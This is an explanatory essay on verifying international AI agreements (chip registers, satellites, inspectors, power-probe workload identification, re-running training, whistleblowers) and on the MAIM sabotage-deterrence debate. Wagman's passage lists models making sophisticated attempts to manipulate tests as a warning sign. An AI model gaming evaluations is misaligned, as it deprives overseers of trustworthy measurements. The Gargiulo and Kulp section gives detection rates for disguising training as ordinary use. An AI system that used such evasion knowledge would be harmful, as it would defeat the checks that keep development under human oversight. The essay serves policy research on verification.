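*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that a company did the computing it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the company's known data centres did no undeclared computing, and that no large data centre is hidden. Anyone trying to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so excellent monitoring of known sites is of little use if nobody looks for hidden ones.

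They propose six "layers" of checks: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle cover all four parts by itself, but they are meant to back each other up. For example, a state that tampered with its chips would need engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal it. The table lists these tools and others that would support them.

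| Tool | What it can detect | What it exposes | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Chips that are not where their owner says | Who owns how many chips, and where | Proposed; sales records and export licences cover parts of it |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared sites | Little from orbit; customers' electricity use | In use, though not for a treaty |
| On-site inspectors | Missing equipment, hidden rooms, machines that should be off | Site layout and whatever inspectors see or hear | Routine at nuclear and chemical plants; proposed for AI |
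| Chips that record their own work | The code and data that a known chip ran | Potentially everything, unless encrypted | Security features on sale; recording at prototype stage |
| Network taps and power sensors | Work that does not match the declaration | Data traffic; much less from power readings | Laboratory prototypes |
| Re-running parts of training | A false account of a declared run | Code, data and model, unless the test machine is sealed off | Research methods, untried between states |
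| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Whatever staff choose or happen to reveal | Established in other fields |

Baker and colleagues looked only at computing that takes thousands of advanced chips several months, and found a plausible answer to every method of cheating they considered. But they concluded that a determined state could probably get around the devices on and near the chips until engineers had made a lot of progress. Only the layers of checking that rely on people could start soon.

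### Finding the chips and the sites

**Chip tracking** would work much as in MIRI's draft. Officials would follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and later transfers would need permission. Inspectors would check a random sample instead of every chip. If a country had registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them to a hidden site, inspectors who asked to see 300 chips chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that its owner could not produce. If the country had moved only 1,000, they would need to ask for about 3,000 to have the same chance. The chips would also need identities that are hard to fake, or an owner could show the same chip twice.

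A register would reveal where a country keeps its computing power, which would worry military planners. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which is surely more sensitive information. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking is enough to control new chips, because governments could, as a last resort, stop production at the few factories that make them. They leave aside the legal and commercial obstacles, which would be large.

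Satellites can find large data centres mainly because of their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

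Electricity records can help confirm a suspicion that a building is a data centre, because data centres draw a steady load all day while most buildings use less power at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load, and an inspector needs the power company's cooperation to see the records.

How useful these methods are depends heavily on where a treaty sets its limit. At 40 percent of peak speed, a site with 10,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about three days. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same site would need almost eight years to reach. Satellites could therefore do much to enforce the higher limit but would miss many of the sites that could break the lower one. All of these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot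 rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the operators deliberately conceal them.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

**Inspectors** at a data centre could compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. They could count machines, seal doors, install tamper-evident cameras and confirm that idle equipment stays switched off. Scher suggests full-time auditors at the most important AI organisations, modelled on the inspectors the US nuclear regulator has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But inspectors cannot see what running chips are computing.

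*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the best-known technical method for checking compliance. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights that inspectors could retrieve. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to show how it produced that snapshot. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of an undeclared one. The method works only on chips that inspectors can reach, so Shavit also proposes monitoring the supply chain to prevent anyone from collecting many untracked chips.

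Baker and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, in which chips would run only approved system software and sign a certificate for each piece of work. The certificate might confirm that a model came from particular code and data. Encryption could hide the details from inspectors, who would learn only whether the work had passed an agreed test. Nvidia already sells chips with some of the necessary security features, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried such features in a pilot with Anthropic.

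The weak point is that the country under inspection owns the chips and may also have designed them. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security technologies. Some flaws are in the hardware, and no update can fix them. Replacing 4 million flawed chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate **devices attached to the chips** avoid some of these problems, because both sides could examine a simple sensor before installing it. A network tap records a sample of the data that chips exchange and compares it with what the declared work should produce. Manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment that connects the chips for a tap to capture all of that traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster, without requiring a processor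 that both sides trust. This would provide raw evidence of what a known cluster did, but it would not help find a hidden one.

Power sensors give cruder information and expose fewer secrets. If a company declared work that needed 60 percent of a site's capacity for a month, but the chips drew nearly full power throughout, it would have to explain the extra power use. A small violation could still fall within the margin of error, and this matters more each year as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

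**Re-running** tests whether the developer's account of a declared training run is true. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used between them. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, run the declared code on the declared data from the saved copy, and check whether the result roughly matches the next copy. Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer has lied about 1 percent of them. Re-running 300 intervals would take 3 percent of the original compute and have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false interval.

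The same calculation on AI chips can give slightly different results each time, so inspectors must allow for small differences. A cheat may be able to fake a record that stays within that margin. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such fakes as an unsolved problem.

Re-running would also put a developer's most valuable secrets into an inspector's machine. One solution is to use a small, sealed computing cluster. The inspecting side supplies and guards the chips, so it knows that the test is genuine. The inspected side controls the building and can make sure that only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves it.

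**Whistleblowers** could expose violations without any of this equipment. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its first Gemini models, so a secret project on that scale would depend on many people keeping quiet. Inspectors could let employees read their employer's declarations confidentially and meet with employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and cash rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010.

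The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for staff interviews by giving inspectors the right to question people at a site. Both methods would become less effective as AI takes over more of the research, because a secret project would need fewer people. A violator could also use a small, closely watched team from the start. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet about fifteen years passed before a defector revealed its size.

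### Chips already sold, and the gap with China

Chip tracking works best for chips that have not been made yet. By January 2026, companies had already sold or delivered the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Registering those companies' chips would be simple if the American government required it.

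The rest are harder to find. In an Epoch count of 20.2 million chips, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Of the remainder, China has 1.12 million, and smaller companies and unknown owners have about 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use this count, think that many of these could also be traced. That would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for, which is a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster.

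Knowing who owns a chip does not tell inspectors where it is or who uses it. Epoch's researchers had located only 15 percent of the chips, although they looked only at large facilities. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Inspectors would therefore need records from the companies that rent out computing power as well as from those that buy chips.

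For an agreement between the United States and China, the main uncertainty is how many AI chips China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to estimate the number from demand for AI services. The result depends on the share of China's chips in use at any moment, which could be from 10 to 30 percent, and a one-point change in that share moves the total by roughly 186,000 H100s. An estimate this imprecise could not show whether a Chinese declaration had omitted enough chips for a frontier training run.

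Individual sites are easier to judge. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its computing capacity at about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. The Chinese site has up to 286 megawatts for AI, enough for roughly 286,000 H100s at one kilowatt each. Huawei's chips do less computing with the same electricity, so an estimate based only on the power supply would have been too high.

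The gap between American and Chinese chip production is also wide. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, partly because American export controls keep it from buying the best manufacturing equipment. China also obtains Nvidia chips, so this estimate doesn't measure the gap between the two countries' total stocks. If an agreement required equal access, the United States would probably have to open many more chips to inspection than China, which some members of Congress would surely resent.

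Export controls both help and hinder a future agreement. They slow China's accumulation of chips, which would give the United States more time to react if China cheated. But they also create a smuggling trade, and smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing from a register. A Chinese company that declared its smuggled chips would be admitting to a crime under American law, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty for owners who came forward, and perhaps a promise of legal chips later.

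American officials also have limited knowledge of who uses the chips sold legally. ChinaTalk argues that the United States needs to make cloud companies check their customers' identities, as banks do, even to enforce its present rules. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Washington and American AI companies moved to stop chip smuggling, the rental of chips just outside China, and the training of Chinese models on American models' answers. Tighter rules like these could produce better records for inspectors to use later, but they also give Chinese developers a stronger reason to build an independent supply chain, which American officials would find harder to monitor.

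Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could relax its export ban if China let inspectors confirm how it used imported chips. American companies could then sell more, and China would have a reason to accept inspections even if it did not share American fears about AI.

### Training that is hard to recognise

A developer could also break a limit on training without owning a large data centre. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that training spread over many sites, each too small to need registration, could exceed every limit now in law or under discussion. His conclusions rest partly on extrapolation from much smaller experiments. He thinks the best countermeasures are chip registers, whistleblowers, and limits on the memory as well as the speed of unregistered sites, because these do not depend on spotting a large building.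 If the sites belonged to different cloud companies, each company would see only an ordinary customer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that the companies would have to share information to detect the training.

Even at a known site, inspectors have to distinguish training a model from running a finished one to answer questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a fairly simple method. An inspector reads the code once to confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, and records their power use at the same time. After that, the inspector monitors only the power use and investigates if the pattern changes. Scher and Thiergart think such measurements could be among the most effective checks if governments needed an agreement soon, because they require little access and no new technology.

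In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) have since tested a more precise version. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings while it trained or ran 17 AI models and did 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training is recognisable largely because the chip's power use drops briefly when it pauses its heavy calculations to update the model's weights.

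The researchers then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways. The software, which had been trained on other disguises, detected three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, but adding a rule aimed at the power drop raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, even when they went undetected.

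These are good results for a cheap probe, but they come from one chip and fairly small models. With a 3 percent error rate, the test would misclassify about 300 of 10,000 chips at any moment, so inspectors would have to look for patterns that lasted. The tests also left out reinforcement learning, which frontier developers now rely on heavily. In this form of training, a model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, which looks a lot like ordinary use. A treaty that banned training but allowed unlimited use would need a better test.

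AI progress is hardest for inspectors to detect when it requires very little compute. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that used fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only at scale. A secret research group could therefore collect promising ideas but would need more chips to learn how well they work at scale.

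Scher lists 28 possible ways to check restrictions on research, including interviews, search warrants from an international judge, and AI systems that review a company's code and report only violations. He guesses that making such research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its present level, but calls the figure speculative. AI systems that do the research themselves complicate the estimate because they are easy to copy and hard to find, although few people would object to monitoring them as closely as necessary.

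The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest of the four weapons treaties to a parallel for restricting this kind of research. This research needs few people and ordinary equipment, and much of it has peaceful uses. Governments that want to restrict it will probably have to depend mainly on informants.

### How quickly inspectors must find a breach

A check is useful only if it leaves time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both pause development but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumed development at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After two years of the pause, it would need less than six months because it would have many more chips.

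Annual inspections might therefore be enough at first. Two years later, a breach that began just after one inspection could put the follower level with the leader about six months before the next inspection. More frequent and thorough checks cost more, and at some point deterring a breach costs more than the agreement is worth to its members. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling the cost makes it unworkable from the first day.

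If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would initially need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The gap between American and Chinese computing power therefore makes an agreement easier to police for as long as the gap lasts.

The dates come from an invented scenario, so they do not predict when a real agreement would fail. The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers, and it gives negotiators a reason to limit growth in chips as well as training. A freeze on new chips would stop chip growth from shortening the window, although better algorithms still could.

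### Wagman's pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks rivals can manage with imperfect checks. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) starts from the problem that neither country will hold back if it suspects the other of going ahead in secret. The two are also unlikely to agree on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI. But neither gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, build their own successors or help cause a biological disaster, and she would limit a pact to dangers of that kind.

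Wagman wants the United States and China to agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. These signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, or an unusual increase in computing power. When the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified work. Evaluators embedded in each company could help, but Wagman points out that they do not tell Washington what Beijing is doing. Because perfect verification is impossible, she wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that keeping the agreement is the better choice.

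Some of her warning signs would be much easier for a rival to check than others. Satellites and chip registers could reveal a jump in computing power. The signs closest to the danger are the hardest to observe from outside. A rise in automated research, for example, would show up mainly in a company's internal records, and a foreign government would need inspectors, sealed test machines or informants to learn of it.

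Wagman also chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, whose members agree on common rules against money laundering and review how well each member applies them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses the task force as a model for overseeing AI computing without a formal treaty. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks become more wary of dealing with those countries. This puts pressure on a small country that needs foreign banks, but it would put much less on the United States or China.

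Between those two, the most believable penalty for cheating is that the other side also resumes. The prisoner's dilemma from earlier shows when this could be enough to deter cheating. Suppose that each country gets 3 a year while both hold back, that a secret cheat gets 5 a year until it is caught, and that both then race and get 1 a year. Over ten years, an honest country gets 30. A cheat caught after one year gets 5 for that year and 1 for each of the other nine, or 14 in total. Cheating beats honesty only if it stays hidden for more than five years, so even slow and patchy inspections would deter it.

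This assumes that the victim can still catch up after discovering the breach. If one secret year were enough to gain a permanent lead, the cheat would not fall back to 1 a year, because the victim would resume racing too late. Wagman's proposal to brake early helps because a country that cheated while AI was still well short of the dangerous level would need longer to gain such a lead.

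## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that governments would sabotage a rival's AI project before it finished if they feared it could win a permanent lead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither Cold War superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could always strike back. Under MAIM, a state would not try to dominate others through AI because it would expect them to wreck its project.

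A few months before the paper came out, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches people at most mental work. A rival would see such a programme as the kind of bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to prevent.

### The argument and its premises

The case for MAIM rests on five premises:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others, and if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
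2. Rivals cannot rely on its promise not to use superintelligence against them.
3. Rivals can see a bid for superintelligence early enough to act.
4. They can stop or seriously delay it at a price they are willing to pay.
5. The state considering the bid knows all this and would rather hold back.

If the first four are true, rivals have reason to sabotage the project. If the fifth is also true, they will seldom need to.

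Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend most of these premises against critics. On the first premise, they worry less about any single weapon than about a state that could invent new weapons much faster than anyone else. They expect the decisive lead to come from fully autonomous AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion and which is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. On the fourth, they point out that frontier data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, that security at most AI labs is "remarkably lax", and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

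States would follow an escalation ladder, starting with espionage, then covertly disrupting training runs, then launching open cyberattacks. They would physically attack data centres only as a last resort. Each step is meant to show growing alarm and give the other side a chance to stop.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose ways to keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable, and learn to distinguish those from data centres that only run consumer services. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians. They would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals thought they were preparing a bid for dominance. Later, inspections could replace some of the spying.

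Two other policies accompany MAIM. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces so that it does not fall behind. Both are in tension with MAIM. Protecting a lab's models from terrorists also hinders the spying by rival states that MAIM depends on. A country that competes hard builds the same huge data centres as one seeking dominance, so rivals may be unable to tell which it is doing.

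### Whether this is already happening

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM partly as a description, arguing that states are already approaching such a standoff because they have the motive and the means, even without an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the minimal forms need no new treaty, although the more stable ones include verification. Not needing a treaty would be a big advantage over MIRI's draft treaty, which also permits attacks on AI projects but needs a coalition first. Hendrycks and Schmidt are more cautious in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they only "expect" that MAIM will become the default.

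The cautious version fits the evidence better. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think in these terms so far. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

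The talk in Washington has since become more heated. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A hostile opinion piece, Aliran's *Washington's AI insecurity is edging the world towards catastrophe* (2026), reports that a security analyst at an American think tank urged the government in September to consider espionage, cyber and "kinetic" (physical) measures, though one analyst's advice is not government policy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear national strategy for AI deterrence a significant gap. It recommends a strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, which would discourage the attacks that are supposed to keep the United States in check under MAIM.

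### When sabotage pays

A simple condition shows when a government would gain from sabotage. Let *p* be the probability that the rival's project will give it dominance if nobody interferes, and *L* the loss if it does. An attack removes a share *e* of that danger and costs *C*, which includes the expected cost of retaliation. The attack is better than doing nothing when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

The numbers below are invented, with *L*, the loss from being dominated, set at 1,000. A strike on data centres might directly cause the attacker a loss of 100 and carry a 30 percent chance of retaliation as bad as being dominated. The attacker's expected loss would then be 100 + 0.3 × 1,000, or 400.

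| Action (invented numbers) | Cost | Share of danger removed | Better than nothing when *p* is above | Best choice when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 10 | 20% | 5% | 5–25% |
| Open cyberattack | 60 | 40% | 15% | 25–85% |
| Strike on data centres | 400 | 80% | 50% | above 85% |

The last column reproduces the escalation ladder. A strike is better than doing nothing once *p* passes 50 percent, but a cyberattack is better than a strike until *p* reaches 85 percent because it costs much less.

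The ladder therefore depends on its lower steps. If AI companies improved their security until covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer worked, a rival would have to choose between doing nothing and a physical strike, and it would strike at 50 percent rather than 85. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to racing, but they warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would rest solely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

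Uncertainty can make an attack either less or more attractive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things that an adversary of the United States may doubt: that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten other countries' survival. If the adversary puts the probability of the first two at 50 percent each and the third at 40 percent, the probability that all three are true, *p*, is 10 percent, and only covert sabotage is worthwhile. If American reassurances cut the third figure to 10 percent, *p* falls to 2.5 percent and even covert sabotage is no longer worthwhile.

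But uncertainty about a rival's *progress* can have the opposite effect. Suppose a government discovers a huge new data centre and thinks it is equally likely to be a harmless cloud service or a bid for dominance with a 90 percent chance of success. On average, *p* is 45 percent, so the best immediate choice is a cyberattack, with an expected gain of 120, even though there is a 50 percent chance that it would hit a harmless project.

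If the government could wait until it knew the truth, it would strike only a real bid, and its expected gain would rise to 160. But a real bid might become impossible to stop while the government waits. If the chance of that exceeds 25 percent, the government does better to attack immediately. Faster AI progress can therefore lead to more attacks on harmless projects, even if no government becomes more aggressive.

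All this assumes that the attacker correctly judges the harm it would suffer from retaliation, which could include nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they think either might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the other's AI systems were clearly improving themselves explosively. They also expect a race to worsen tensions over Taiwan because of its chip industry.

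### Whether rivals would see a bid coming

The third premise may be the weakest. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, accepts most of the logic of MAIM but doubts that the United States and China can watch each other's progress well enough to act on it. A false alarm could lead to an unnecessary attack and retaliation. If a state missed a real bid for dominance, its rival could succeed.

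Spies would naturally watch chips, computing power and data centres. Arnold thinks better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data could matter as much, and these are much harder to see. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost far less to develop than American frontier models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Progress could also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, or be spread across many labs and sites.

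Spying creates risks of its own. An agent placed in a lab to see how close it is to superintelligence can also steal its methods, so the lab's government has good reason to treat monitoring and theft alike. Rival governments would also have reason to spread false information to make their progress look slower. Arnold fears that each could then decide it is safer to attack first, because it expects the other to attack on suspicion of a breakthrough.

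Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They add that most projections put the time from fully autonomous AI research to superintelligence at months or years, which would give rivals plenty of time to respond. Abecassis, a critic at MIRI, thinks the transition could take days or weeks.

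They are right that the two countries would have equally poor information without a doctrine of sabotage. But the doctrine would affect how a government responded to a mistaken report. Officials who had spent years preparing to disable foreign data centres, and telling the other side so, would find it harder to wait for better evidence. The ladder reduces this risk somewhat because its first steps do little damage, but it helps least when progress is so fast that a government feels it must skip them.

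### Whether the threat would deter anyone

The ability to sabotage a rival's project might not deter the rival from starting it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND argued in 2025 that halting a project voluntarily leaves a state in essentially the same position as losing it to sabotage. If so, a leader may as well attempt the project.

Let *G* be the value of a successful bid, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *D* any harm the sabotage does beyond ending the project. If running the project costs little compared with *G*, the leader holds back only when *s* × *D* is greater than (1 − *s*) × *G*. With invented values of 100 for *G* and 90 percent for *s*, *D* must exceed about 11. If *G* is 10,000 and *s* is unchanged, *D* must exceed about 1,100.

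An objection nicknamed the "jackpot jinx" extends this reasoning to the case where superintelligence could bring unlimited wealth and power. No finite penalty would then be enough to deter a state from racing. Each state would do better by racing than by holding back, whatever the other did, and attacking would look better than doing nothing. Mutual restraint would therefore be unstable, unlike under MAD, where a first strike ruins the attacker too.

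An infinite prize is an implausible assumption, though, because it would outweigh even the threat of nuclear retaliation. The leader might also lose control of what it builds, which makes the attempt worth less. If the prize is finite, whether the threat works depends on how reliable and how damaging the sabotage is. The objection is still right that the threat gets weaker as the prize grows, and supporters of MAIM say the prize is enormous.

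#### Why a shared danger may not restrain a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows mathematically how the danger of losing control of AI can fail to restrain two rivals. It models a race already under way, in which the winner takes everything and a disaster would hurt both sides equally.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of disaster whoever finishes first, and a disaster is worth −1,000 to each side. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. Finishing first then has an expected value of 70 − 300, or −230, and finishing second has an expected value of −300. Both are terrible, but finishing first is better by 70. It would still be better by 70 if the disaster were ten times worse, because the expected loss from disaster is the same whether a side finishes first or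 second.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse. He also predicts that smaller AI disasters would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. To remedy this, he proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize with the loser.

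An earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND gave a more optimistic result. As Tan summarises it, mutual restraint becomes stable when the expected harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. This matches the assurance game described earlier. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND model covers players who can still choose whether to start a race. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries.

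Tan's result helps MAIM in one way, because a shared danger that does little to discourage racing could still encourage sabotage. The disaster cancels out of each player's decision only because each expects the other to deploy if it does not. A state that can sabotage its rival's project has another option, in which nobody deploys and the disaster never happens. That option becomes more attractive the worse the disaster would be.

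Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to go ahead. The rival would have to divert money from research to protecting its project. Threats tied to the riskiest methods, such as handing all research to AI, could push it towards safer ones. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know what it intended. These benefits are real, but they would slow and expose the rival's project without deterring it. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that any state would continue at all costs against such a response, but they offer this as a prediction, without evidence.

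#### The limits of the nuclear analogy

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) was stable because each side could still retaliate after the worst first strike. Neither could gain by attacking, so neither had to hurry. Mazarr argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the reverse, since it depends on constant readiness to strike first. AI projects must stay vulnerable for it to work, whereas the nuclear powers made themselves safer by hiding their missiles in submarines.

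The RAND critics also doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack could presumably prevent it. Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because nobody would know when the critical moment had arrived.

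Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM by the standards of a different policy. They argue that MAIM does not need guaranteed retaliation because it relies on preemption, as in American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, had objected that a victim may not know who sabotaged its project, but Hendrycks and Khoja say it does not have to know. They add that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions never held perfectly, and that MAIM only has to last for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

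This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM fails to copy MAD, but it also means that the long nuclear peace is no evidence that MAIM would work. The Iranian example is not very reassuring either, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do.

Critics have also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage in response is self-defence. They expect international norms to change as officials come to understand the stakes. Their defence is convincing if the target is seeking total dominance. But a company may build the same data centre to sell software, and its government will then see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

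### Resilience and reassurance instead

Several critics reject the first premise, that superintelligence would bring sudden dominance. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and discoveries to take years to become working weapons or products. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months could grow very quickly once AI did all the research, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that it will not.

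Mazarr's own plan, Resilient Equilibrium, is nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep up in AI, improve its intelligence about the other, and spread out and protect its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, without disrupting American technological progress.

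In the condition for sabotage, protecting data centres reduces *e*, the share of the danger that an attack can remove. If a strike removed only 30 percent of the danger rather than 80, it would never be worthwhile, because the attacker would gain at most 300 and lose 400. But the plan does little about loss of control, and would make a project that was about to produce a dangerous superintelligence harder for outsiders to stop.

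Patell and Guest would reduce *p* instead, by having the United States convince rivals that it would not use superintelligence to threaten their survival. Public promises are the simplest method, and breaking one would damage the country's reputation. They admit that reputation may matter little once a country has overwhelming power. Leaders and their aims also change, so a sincere promise by one president is weak evidence of what the next will do. A convincing commitment might require ways to make an attack with superintelligence very difficult or impossible, and the most effective of these could depend on technology that does not exist yet. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible when rivals are unsure about American capabilities and intentions, as they are today.

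### A line that both sides can recognise

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it and can avoid triggering it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (Abecassis) therefore treats a clearly communicated red line as part of any deterrent. It finds that MAIM does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

When a red line is unclear, rivals may sabotage harmless projects by mistake, which weakens deterrence as well as starting fights. Suppose that sabotage would inflict a loss of 100 on a state, and that rivals would attack 70 percent of real bids for dominance. If they never attacked harmless projects, a bid would carry an expected loss of 70. But if they also attacked 40 percent of harmless projects, a state that held back would still expect to lose 40. A bid would then add only 30 to its expected losses, so the threat would have lost more than half its deterrent effect.

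Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does have a red line, which is fully autonomous AI research on a huge scale. They also argue that a deterrent doesn't need a precise one. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable".

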